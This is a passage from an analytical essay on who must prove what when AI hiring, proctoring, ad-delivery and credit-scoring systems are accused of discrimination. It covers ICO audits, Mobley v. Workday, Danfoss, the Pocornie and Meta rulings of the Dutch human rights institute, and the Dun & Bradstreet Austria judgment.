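### Who had to demonstrate what to the ICO

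UK data protection law puts more of the burden on companies than Local Law 144 does. A company that decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller" and must be able to show that it follows the law's main principles, which include fairness and accuracy. A company that only handles data on a customer's instructions is a "processor" and has fewer duties.

Several providers had wrongly called themselves processors, and some had tried to pass all responsibility to the recruiters who used their tools. One provider's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the provider's. These companies had avoided their duties by the way they classified themselves, much as a New York employer can, but the ICO's auditors could see what the companies actually did with the data. A provider that uses data from many recruiters to train one central model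 is a controller regardless of its contracts, and most of the providers had built their tools this way.

The ICO also counted missing evidence against the companies. Many could not show that they were entitled to reuse candidates' data to train and test their tools. Companies that guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity generally could not show that the guesses were reliable. The auditors did not have to prove that the guesses were wrong or that anyone had suffered discrimination as a result. Of the three authorities, only the ICO asked companies to prove something about how their tools worked and treated failure to do so as a fault.

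The consequences were mild, however. The ICO made 296 recommendations, of which the companies accepted 97% in full and 3% in part. It later followed up with certain companies that had serious outstanding problems and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards" carrying out its advice, but not that they had fixed the problems.

The published report does not name the companies in its case studies, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether Organisation A had her profile, and an employer can't tell whether it is a customer of one of these companies. The ICO (2024) also published a list of questions for employers to ask before buying a hiring tool. An employer with enough bargaining power could use them to make a vendor produce its test results, but a small firm may have to accept what the vendor offers.

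### Do light duties keep small companies in the market?

There is a serious argument against asking more of employers than New York does. Columbia News Service reported that some of the city's employers avoided hiring software altogether after Local Law 144 took effect, even though the city had not yet taken action against anyone. Mayuga told the City Council that her department had tried to balance businesses' needs against applicants' rights.

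Heavier duties would burden small employers most. If an employer had to pay $50,000 for a study of whether its tool predicts job performance, the study would cost $50 per hire for a company that hires 1,000 people a year and $2,500 per hire for one that hires 20. The smaller company probably also has too few applicants for a useful study. It would probably drop the tool and have a manager read the applications, and nobody audits the manager for bias. Applicants would be worse off if the manager were less fair than the software.

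This is a good reason not to make every small employer prove that its tool is fair, but a weaker reason to exempt vendors, because most of those the ICO audited supplied one central model to all their customers. If 500 employers use the same model, the vendor can commission a single $50,000 study for $100 per customer. The study would test whether the model is fair, which small employers are least able to check themselves, though it would not show how each employer uses the scores. A new vendor with five customers would still struggle to pay for one, so a vendor's duty could grow with the number of people its tool scores.

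Some of the reluctance in New York also came more from confusion than from cost. Eli Freedberg, a lawyer at Littler Mendelson, told Bloomberg Government that the city had been slow to issue its rules and that there was a lot of ambiguity. He thought many companies might pause using AI tools until they knew whether the law covered them. A clearer definition of what the law covers would help those companies without weakening its requirements.

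The ICO's experience also supports light duties. The companies it audited shared their design documents and rejected none of its recommendations, whereas companies that expect a fine have reason to call their lawyers and hand over as little as possible. The companies that agreed to take part may have had less to hide, though. They also knew that refusing might not keep the auditors out, because the ICO can order an audit.

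## Mobley v. Workday: who can get the evidence

The ICO's auditors could read the design documents for hiring tools because the companies gave them access. A rejected applicant who wants the same documents usually has to sue. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to collect and sort job applications.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out Mobley's allegations. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, and every application failed. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. His résumé shows he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically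 Black college, so software could infer his race and approximate age.

Mobley alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this, and told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify those characteristics. Goldman Sachs gave a similar defence of the Apple Card, and it has the same weakness here. As of late August 2026, no court had decided whether the tools discriminate, and the reported rulings concerned whom Mobley can sue, who can join him and what evidence he can obtain.

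### When a vendor acts for an employer

Federal job discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was neither, because it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it lacked supporting facts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley added facts, the EEOC filed a brief supporting him, and in July 2024 Lin let most of the case go ahead.

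The judge held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers give it a task they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet company would not be an agent if an employer used its software to sort applicants by birthdate and discard everyone over 40, because the software takes no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The rejection email he received at 1:50 a.m. made it plausible that no person had read his application.

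Lin also asked Workday about an imaginary vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know about the screening could not be liable for intentional discrimination, which would leave nobody liable unless the vendor was.

The ruling could also affect who has to justify the tools. If Workday counts as an employer and the plaintiffs prove a disparity, Workday should bear an employer's burden of defending the practice, and it knows far more about its software than its customers do. But Mobley still has to prove that employers delegated the decision. Workday says its customers can switch off its AI features or ignore them. In the CoreLogic case, the judge ruled for the software company largely because landlords made the final choice.

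Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, holding that Workday's alleged knowledge of its tools' effects was not enough. Mobley can ask to restore those claims if Workday's documents show intent.

### What a hundred rejections can show

At this early stage, Mobley needed only to make a disparity plausible. Lin contrasted his case with that of an Uber driver who tried to infer a disparity from a single data point, his own dismissal. She compared Mobley's record to more than 100 qualified applicants like him all being rejected by one employer.

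That comparison is generous. A hundred applications from one man are not like applications from 100 people, because a weakness in his résumé would count against him each time. Rejection is also common. If each application had a 2% chance of passing the first screen, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 would fail is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 1 in 8. With a 5% chance of passing, it falls to about 1 in 170. So his record might be unremarkable or very strange, depending on how often other applicants pass, and only Workday and the employers know that. Even a very strange record could not show whether race, age or disability was responsible, since Mobley has all three of the characteristics he is suing over.

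This is a good reason to let him look for evidence, but he will need data about other people to win at trial.

### A nationwide claim for applicants over 40

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other people can choose to join. By then, four more plaintiffs over 40 had each described submitting hundreds of applications and getting almost no interviews. The collective action covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

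One of the tools is Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, so the group had no members. Lin thought a "low" label could count as a refusal to recommend, and left the two sides to work out the cutoff. In July 2025 she added to the group people screened by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before.

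The two sides also disagreed about how much Mobley had to prove at this stage. Workday wanted a standard that rose with the amount of evidence the parties had exchanged. Judge Lin rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), partly because a defendant could then withhold important documents until it had won. Detailed allegations and sworn statements were enough. Once the parties have finished exchanging evidence, Workday can ask her to break up the group, and she will look at what the plaintiffs have found.

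Workday also objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so notices could go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that a claim of widespread discrimination is no reason to withhold notice from the people affected. Applicants can join without showing that they would have got a job, because they are asking for an order that lets them compete on equal terms. Their qualifications may matter later if they seek damages.

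### Two more rulings on the law

Workday tried to have the age claim dismissed, relying on the two federal appeals court decisions that exclude job applicants from the law and on Congress's failed attempts to add them. Lin rejected the argument on March 6, 2026. She was persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the law covers applicants, although courts no longer have to defer to agencies.

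She had already reached that conclusion in a footnote in 2024, and Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up the March order's effect as "not much, carry on". The question remains a serious risk for the plaintiffs. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal on it immediately, because an appeal would not end the case any sooner. Workday can presumably raise it again after a final judgment, and if it won then, the nationwide age claim would fail however good the evidence was.

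California law may give some plaintiffs another route. In 2024 Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday helped employers break California law, because he had not identified an employer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew about the discrimination. The plaintiffs, who now include three women, later sued Workday for its own conduct. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Lin allowed this claim on June 22, 2026. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and its liability under this law doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable.

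Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that at a hearing a week earlier, Lin had called Workday's position "odd" because a California company that escaped California law might instead be subject to the laws of all 50 states. Her ruling lets the plaintiffs pursue claims based on sex, race and age without first proving a case against each employer, but they still need evidence that the tools produced a disparity.

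### Bias tests curated by lawyers

Workday had tested its tools for bias, and the plaintiffs wanted the data, the code and the results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused their request on May 29, 2026. She accepted that the tests were relevant but held that attorney-client privilege covered them. This privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers from an opponent.

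Privilege normally protects what a client tells a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that code and data prepared by engineers were facts. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, explains why they lost. Beeler relied on a 2004 case from Georgia in which a judge held that raw data is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking.

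So it was not enough for Workday to show that a lawyer had ordered the tests. One of its in-house lawyers stated that the company's attorneys had curated the data, that the tests were done for legal advice and not for business, and that Workday had never given the results to a regulator. Only people who needed the tests for legal advice could see them. The party claiming privilege has to justify the claim, but Workday could do this by describing tests that the plaintiffs were not allowed to see.

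The reasoning applies better to the choice of data than to the results. A list of the groups and jobs a lawyer chose to compare could reveal what worried her, but a single figure, such as the ratio of recommendation rates for older and younger applicants, would reveal much less.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", by failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and by showing some HiredScore tests to an outside auditor. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Beeler rejected these arguments, holding that mentioning the tests' existence outside the lawsuit was not enough to waive privilege. So Workday can tell customers that it tests for bias without giving applicants the results.

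But Workday cannot safely use those results to defend itself. If it told the court that its tests had found no bias, it would risk having to produce the results. That protects the plaintiffs from a one-sided account, though it doesn't give them any evidence.

Other companies may struggle to copy Workday. Favro's *AI Governance* contrasts the decision with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which a judge refused to protect a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs because it was a business document. Tests that a company runs for a regulator are also hard to keep private, and Houston Harbaugh advises companies to separate them from the tests they run for legal advice. A company that does this could test privately and have a good idea of what a published bias audit would find before commissioning one.

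### Applicant records that Workday stores

Raw data isn't privileged, so the plaintiffs could have repeated the tests themselves with the applicants' records. They asked Workday for those too, but Beeler denied the request because Workday did not have "control" of the records. She read "control" to mean a legal right to obtain them on demand.

Workday stores the records on its own systems, but its standard contract makes them the customer's property. Workday may disclose them only when the law requires it, and the customer can ask a court to block the disclosure. The plaintiffs pointed out that the contract allows disclosure under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give Workday control of the records. The result is close to circular, because Workday may hand over the records if a court orders it to, but the court won't order it to unless Workday is already entitled to them.

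The rule still makes sense because the employers own the records and were not parties to the lawsuit, and because applicants gave them personal information for a different purpose. If storing data were always enough to make a company hand it over, anyone suing a cloud company could obtain all its customers' files without asking them. A subpoena, a legal demand for evidence from someone outside the lawsuit, goes to the employer and gives it a chance to object.

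But some subpoenaed employers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler noted this and encouraged everyone to work together on a solution, without requiring a particular one. An employer has little reason to help, because its records might show that it discriminated too, and it could become the next defendant.

Lin had been more optimistic a year earlier, when she approved the age group. She thought Workday could probably use the court-order exception to find the people who should receive notices. Workday had confirmed that it could see which customers used its AI features and, if those customers consented, what score each applicant received. Finding people to notify is a different task from producing evidence, but both use much of the same data.

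The plaintiffs asked Lin to overturn Beeler's order. The rule on producing documents covers "possession" as well as control, and on June 15 Lin told Workday to address possession. On June 24 she called Beeler's decision "well-reasoned" and left it in place. Houston Harbaugh does not report whether she ruled separately on possession.

### Why the plaintiffs need records from each employer

A combined figure for all of Workday's customers would not be enough, even if Workday volunteered one. Suppose two employers each treat older and younger applicants identically, but one accepts a much smaller share of applicants than the other.

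| Employer | Younger applicants recommended | Older applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Both | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

There is no disparity at either employer, but in the combined figures older applicants are recommended less than half as often, which looks like severe discrimination. The gap appears because older people applied more often to the stricter employer. Combined figures can also hide a real disparity in the same way.

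The plaintiffs don't need all 1.1 billion applications, though. Suppose a tool recommends 30% of younger applicants and 27% of older ones. By the same test for chance as before, *z* reaches 2 with about 1,800 applicants in each age group. One large employer could supply those 3,600 applications. Ten could supply 36,000, which would give a reasonable idea of whether the pattern holds across different jobs.

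Choosing which ten is the harder problem. If the plaintiffs use only employers who cooperate, Workday can say the sample is unrepresentative. It may well be, since employers who suspect their own figures look bad have the most reason to resist.

### Workday's own workforce reports

The plaintiffs won one dispute in May, when Beeler ordered Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports and its filings with the office that oversees federal contractors. EEO-1 reports count a company's workers by race and sex, and the EEOC has proposed to stop collecting them. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so Beeler thought the documents were relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities.

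EEO-1 reports don't give workers' ages, so they can't support the age claim, the only one Judge Lin has approved for a nationwide group. They also leave out applicants. The contractor filings may be more useful if they include applicants.

CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that Beeler considered even imperfect statistics to have some value as evidence of disparate impact. But she tied these documents to Workday's knowledge, which limits how much they help the plaintiffs, because disparate impact doesn't require knowledge and Lin has already held that knowledge alone doesn't prove intent. In June, Lin also struck out the plaintiffs' new theory that Workday was liable for how it had hired its own staff, because they had not asked permission to add it.

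### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

| What they must prove | Evidence they need | Can they get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Workday acted as the employers' agent | How employers used scores and automatic rejections | Partly from Workday's documents and witnesses, and partly from employers |
| The tools work in a similar way for different employers | Design documents and customer settings | Workday has produced documents, but the plaintiffs can't see its privileged tests |
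| Older, Black or disabled applicants do worse | Scores and outcomes for many applicants, with their age, race or disability | Not from Workday under the May order; possibly by subpoena |
| The tools caused the difference | Scores compared with employers' own decisions | Mostly from the same employer records |

The plaintiffs bear the burden of persuasion on all four. Workday could argue that any disparity comes from the preferences its customers set, and that its software only carries them out. Lin accepts that this might defeat the nationwide claim at the next stage.

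Even complete employer records may lack some of the facts. Many employers don't ask for an applicant's age, so Lin suggested estimating it from graduation dates. Disability will be harder to establish. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that the tools treat medical leave and gaps in employment as signs of poor health. Lin let that claim proceed on the allegation alone, but to prove it, Hughes will need to know which inputs the software uses and how much weight it gives them.

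In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), Workday told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it had no data showing which groups people belonged to in the material it used to evaluate its models for bias. Judge Beeler accepted this. Testing for bias is hard without at least guessing who belongs to which group, so it is somewhat unclear what Workday's tests could have measured. The plaintiffs can't find out while the tests remain privileged.

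If the plaintiffs prove a disparity, Workday would have to defend its tools, for example by showing business necessity on the race claim or a reasonable factor other than age on the age claim. To show that the scores predict good work, its expert would need records of how people performed after they were hired, and those records also belong to the customers. If Workday obtained them for its own expert, it would find it harder to argue that it could not obtain them for the plaintiffs.

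### Does this leave the burden on the wrong party?

The plaintiffs have to prove a disparity without seeing Workday's tests, and they need records that Workday stores but does not have to produce. This seems to put the burden on the party least able to meet it. Public investigators are unlikely to help. The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024 but has since closed its disparate-impact investigations. In November 2025 a judge dismissed Leah Cross's lawsuit to make the agency reopen its investigation of her complaint, ruling that she had no standing to sue.

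The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of the difficulty themselves. In January 2026 Lin wrote that they appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. The *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that they had received a list of Workday's customers in October but had not sent a single subpoena. They also seemed to have waited months to download whole sets of documents they had received. They had never filed the arguments about the bias tests and customer records that Beeler requested in May 2025. If they had, she might have decided both questions much sooner.

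Workday was still producing documents at that point, and some of the work depended on a plan for notifying applicants that Lin didn't approve until December. Still, nobody could know how well subpoenas would work until the plaintiffs tried them. Lin suggested bringing in more lawyers. A case this large may need more money than most rejected applicants' lawyers can spend. That is a real disadvantage, but it is different from a rule that makes the evidence unavailable.

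Another argument for privilege is that it encourages vendors to test their systems. Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 20% chance that a test will find a serious disparity, and that the result would cost the vendor $10 million if a plaintiff obtained it. Without privilege, the test adds $2 million to the vendor's expected losses, which it can avoid by not testing. Privilege removes this reason not to test by keeping the result from the plaintiff.

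But the vendor also has to act on what it finds. Suppose fixing the disparity would cost $3 million, and leaving it would cost the vendor $10 million if applicants sued and won. If applicants can't get the records they need and have only a 10% chance of winning, the vendor expects to lose $1 million and saves money by leaving the tool alone. If they can get the records and have a 50% chance, it expects to lose $5 million and should pay for the fix. Privilege for the vendor's tests is therefore much easier to justify when plaintiffs can obtain the raw data and run their own tests.

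Workday also had other reasons to test, since it advertises its testing to customers. And a state can encourage testing without making the results secret, as Massachusetts did when it treated Earnest's failure to test as a fault.

The privilege ruling seems defensible if the plaintiffs can get applicant records some other way, so the dispute over control matters more. A court could choose a random sample of customers that use the AI features, notify them, hear their objections and have a neutral expert analyse the records with the names removed. The plaintiffs have said they don't need names. They would still have to prove the disparity, but they would no longer depend on which employers chose to cooperate.

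## How European discrimination law treats a system nobody can explain

The plaintiffs suing Workday have to prove a disparity before the company has to justify anything, and they are struggling to get the records that would show one. A Danish trade union had a similar problem with a pay system in the 1980s, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, solved it by moving the burden of persuasion to the employer.

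The employer, the manufacturer Danfoss, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and then added individual supplements, mainly for flexibility, training and length of service, according to the Spanish text of the Court of Justice's judgment (*Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia*, 1989). Workers knew only their total pay, so a woman who earned less than a man doing the same job could not find out which supplement made the difference.

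The union first sued on behalf of two women and showed that men in their grades earned more on average. A Danish arbitration board rejected the claim in 1985 because the figures covered too few workers. The union then submitted figures for 157 workers, among whom the men earned 6.85% more on average than the women.

The larger number made chance a less likely explanation. Suppose pay within a grade typically varies by 15% around the average, and half the workers are women. For 157 workers, the test for chance used in American cases gives

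z = 6.85 / (15 × √(1/78 + 1/79)) ≈ 2.9

For 20 workers, the same gap gives a z of only about 1.0.

The board then asked the Court of Justice who had to prove what. EU law required member states to give women an effective way to enforce their right to equal pay. The Court reasoned that women facing such a system can only compare average pay, so they would have no effective way to enforce that right unless the comparison shifted the burden of proof. It therefore set a rule for any pay system that is "totally lacking in transparency" (the English wording quoted in Sand's *Proving discrimination*, 2021). Once a woman shows that women earn less on average, across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its pay practice does not discriminate.

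The Court expected the burden of proof to make Danfoss's pay system transparent, even without an order to publish anything, because the employer would have to show how it had applied its supplements.

The judgment also limited the explanations an employer could give. Danfoss's side described flexibility as an overall assessment of someone's work, including enthusiasm and initiative. The Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse, so if such an assessment systematically disadvantaged women, the employer must have misused it and could not justify its use. The employer could still reward training, or a willingness to work at varying times and places, if it showed that these mattered for the job. It could reward length of service without special justification.

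A model that scores workers on the overall quality of their work closely resembles Danfoss's flexibility supplement. An American employer could defend a gap between women's and men's scores with evidence that the scores predict performance. A European employer would find the gap much harder to defend under the reasoning in *Danfoss*.

### How the directives made the rule general

*Danfoss* covered an unusual situation, a pay system with no transparency at all. In 1997 the EU adopted a directive, which is a law that member states must put into effect. This directive shifted the burden of proof in sex discrimination cases whether or not the employer's system was opaque. Later directives used almost the same wording for discrimination based on race or ethnic origin, and for discrimination at work based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation.

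A press release on a later case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-415/10* (2012), sets out the rule. The person who complains must first establish "facts from which it may be presumed that there has been discrimination". The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate.

The claimant's initial burden is fairly light. In cases of indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, the claimant has to raise a reasonable suspicion that a practice disadvantages a protected group, according to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023). National courts decide exactly when the burden of proof shifts, as *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) points out, so the same evidence could be enough in one country and too little in another.

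| Question | US disparate impact at work | EU indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| What must the applicant show first? | That a specific practice probably caused a disparity | Facts that support a presumption of discrimination |
| Who loses if the cause of the disparity stays unclear? | The applicant | The employer, once the presumption exists |
| Who has to deal with fairer alternatives? | The applicant must prove that one exists | The employer must show that its practice was necessary |
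| How does the applicant get the employer's evidence? | Through discovery | Under national rules, with no general EU right to it |

The last row explains part of the difference. An American plaintiff has to prove more at the first step, but can demand documents and question witnesses before trial. European claimants can usually demand much less, so more of them would lose if they had to prove the disparity in full. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that even under the lighter European test, people often can't produce the statistics for a first-step case without access to the data and the model, and that discrimination law generally gives them no right to either.

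The directives also prohibit fewer kinds of discrimination outside work. For goods and services, they cover only discrimination based on sex and on race or ethnic origin. A borrower who thinks a credit model gave her a lower score because of her age would need to rely on national law.

### When an employer refuses to answer

Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia in 1961, applied to the German company Speech Design for a job that matched her qualifications. The company rejected her without an interview, advertised the same kind of job again, and rejected her again, never giving a reason. Meister suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked the German courts to make the company produce the file of whoever got the job.

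The Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that EU law gave her no right to that information. But it added that a refusal to disclose anything could be one of the facts that create a presumption of discrimination. The German court could also consider that Speech Design did not dispute her qualifications but had twice declined to interview her.

The Court had ruled similarly in *Case C-104/10* (2011), where University College Dublin refused to give a rejected applicant unredacted documents about how it had chosen students for a course.

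How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent employers refuse too. Suppose 20% of employers in Meister's situation discriminated, and 90% of those refuse to disclose anything. If only 10% of the innocent employers refuse, then the chance that a refusing employer discriminated is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If 60% of innocent employers refuse, the chance is only about 27%. This second case may be closer to real life, because employers have ordinary reasons to keep hiring files confidential. The law firm Claeys & Engels noted after the ruling that the successful applicant also has a right to privacy. It therefore seems right to treat a refusal as one fact among several.

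The claimant's position is still uncertain, though. In *Het kip-ei-probleem van prima facie bewijs bij discriminatie* ("The chicken-and-egg problem of prima facie evidence in discrimination cases"), Veldman (2012) doubted whether national courts could protect claimants properly without a right to information. Meister's case supports that doubt. Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013 because the company's silence, together with the other facts, did not create a presumption of discrimination.

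### Robin Pocornie and the exam software

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam, had to take exams at home during the pandemic. The university used Proctorio, a program that uses a webcam to check that someone is present and to monitor movement. Pocornie said it often failed to detect her and showed messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". Several times it shut her out during an exam and she had to log in again.

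The university denied that it had discriminated. It thought an unstable internet connection was a better explanation than Pocornie's skin colour, and its supplier said an outside investigation had found nothing wrong with the software (Erasmus Magazine, *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, 2022). Pocornie took her complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body. The Racism and Technology Center helped her (Bits of Freedom, *Monthly update on human rights & tech*, 2023). The Institute applies the same shifted burden of proof as a court, but its opinions are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages (Cursor, *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*).

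In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Pocornie had established a presumption of discrimination, which it called the first time anyone had done so for an algorithm. Its *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) gives two main pieces of evidence. Both sides agreed that the software had sometimes caused her trouble, and academic research had found that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin.

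That research was about face detection in general, and Pocornie had no statistics about Proctorio's software. The Institute accepted the research because she had no effective way to examine the program herself. It relied on Court of Justice rulings that let people in that position use more general data. This goes further than *Danfoss*, where the union had figures from the employer's own workforce.

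The university had already offered two pieces of evidence, and the Institute found both too weak. The supplier's outside study was not public, so nobody could check it. The university also cited log data to show that Pocornie had not had exceptional trouble logging in or an unusual number of restarts, but it did not compare her well enough with other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated.

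### How the university met the burden

The university then provided a fuller comparison of Pocornie's login records with those of other students, and in October 2023 the Institute accepted that the software had not discriminated against her. It thought a poor internet connection and her glasses better explained the problems, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023).

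So an organisation can meet a shifted burden of proof even when it did not build the system and cannot explain how it works. The university met it with records of what the software had done, which it could collect without understanding the code.

Those records could show whether Pocornie had had more trouble than other students, but hardly whether Black students as a group had. To test that, the university would have needed to know students' skin colour, which it probably did not record. Suppose the software fails to find a face in 2% of exams for light-skinned students and 6% for dark-skinned students, and each student takes ten exams. About 88% of the dark-skinned students would still have at most one failure, compared with 98% of the light-skinned students. Most dark-skinned students would have ordinary records even though the software failed them three times as often.

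The ruling did not clear other uses of such software, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies* accused the Institute of taking technology companies' word over a Black woman's.

That criticism is not quite fair to the Institute, which refused to rely on the supplier's unpublished study and made the university produce better evidence. The criticism has more force against the Institute's decision not to fault the university for using the software without first having it checked for discrimination. The Institute thought it understandable that the university, under pressure because of the pandemic, had relied on information from Proctorio.

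Pocornie did win on the university's handling of her complaint. The university had taken seven months to deal with it, and the Institute ruled that this delay was discriminatory. The university apologised and said it would review its complaints procedures and reconsider whether to hold exams remotely.

### Who saw Facebook's job adverts

In February 2025 the Institute decided a case against Meta, which had built its own system and had much more data than a university. The evidence came from an experiment by Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates large companies.

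The Global Witness report *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) describes a test using adverts for real jobs, which Global Witness placed on Facebook in six countries. Global Witness asked Facebook to show the adverts to adults who lived in a country or had recently been there, and specified no other characteristics. It chose the option that aims an advert at the people most likely to click on the link. Facebook's algorithm then selected who saw each advert from that audience, and Facebook's advertising tool reported who had seen it.

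In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw an advert for a receptionist were women, and 79% of those who saw one for a chef were men, Ekklesia reported. For a mechanic's job, 96% were men, according to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. Bureau Clara Wichmann is a Dutch women's rights organisation.

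If equal numbers of Dutch women and men use Facebook, a woman was about 32 times as likely as a man to see the receptionist advert. The experiment is more convincing because adverts for some other jobs tilted towards men. If women used Facebook more, or if other advertisers were paying more to reach men, all the adverts should have tilted towards women. A small set of adverts can't show how large the gap is across all jobs on Facebook, but the complainants only had to create a presumption of discrimination.

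They could not see why the algorithm made these choices. It may have predicted, correctly, that women would click on receptionist jobs more often. That would explain the result but would not make it lawful, because a neutral aim such as getting clicks can still put one sex at a disadvantage, which Meta would then have to justify.

Meta said that it did not let advertisers target job adverts by gender, which was irrelevant because Global Witness had not done so. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* quotes the Institute's observation that Meta had acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs and had not refuted that this input could promote stereotypes.

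The Institute found that Meta had not rebutted the presumption of indirect discrimination. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people and to counteract this, which Meta had not shown it was doing.

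The Institute was stricter with Meta than with the university, which it had excused for not checking its software in advance. The difference seems defensible, because the university bought a program in an emergency, while Meta designs its own algorithm and can measure who sees which adverts at any time.

A duty to monitor also removes some of the benefit a company gets from not monitoring its AI system. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes that a claimant could use the results of monitoring as first-step evidence. A company might then prefer not to monitor, but under the Institute's approach the missing results would count against it.

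Good fairness statistics alone would probably not have been enough for Meta. A study published by the Dutch equality body, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, concludes that quantitative methods can form part of a legal assessment but can't prove or prevent discrimination on their own (*Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*, 2026). A court would still have to decide whether Meta's aim was legitimate and whether the company could have pursued it with less harm.

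The decision does not bind Meta, but a Dutch court hearing the same dispute would have to consider it. France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and recommended that Meta change its system within three months (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). Meta rejected that finding (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

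### What a refused customer can learn about a score

Discrimination law gives European claimants no right to see how a system judged them, but data protection law gives them a partial right. In Austria, a mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria when it refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the courts call CK. CK asked how the assessment worked, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained it properly. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information, but the city authorities in Vienna still declined to enforce the ruling.

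The Court of Justice decided the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on February 27, 2025. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and in plain terms, which of the person's data it used and how it used them to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either.

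The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a phone company accepts customers who score at least 60. A customer scores 54, but would have scored 62 with two more years at the same address. By telling the customer this, the company explains what mattered without revealing the whole model. When a refusal depends on two factors together, the company can also explain that changing either one would have been enough. An American refusal notice doesn't have to include this.

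The right applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, although the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Because the explanation covers only one person's score, CK could use it to correct a mistake or spot a suspicious factor, but not to show that the model scores women lower than men.

Companies often answer requests like CK's by citing trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access if it would endanger those secrets, but the Court ruled that a country cannot settle the question in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

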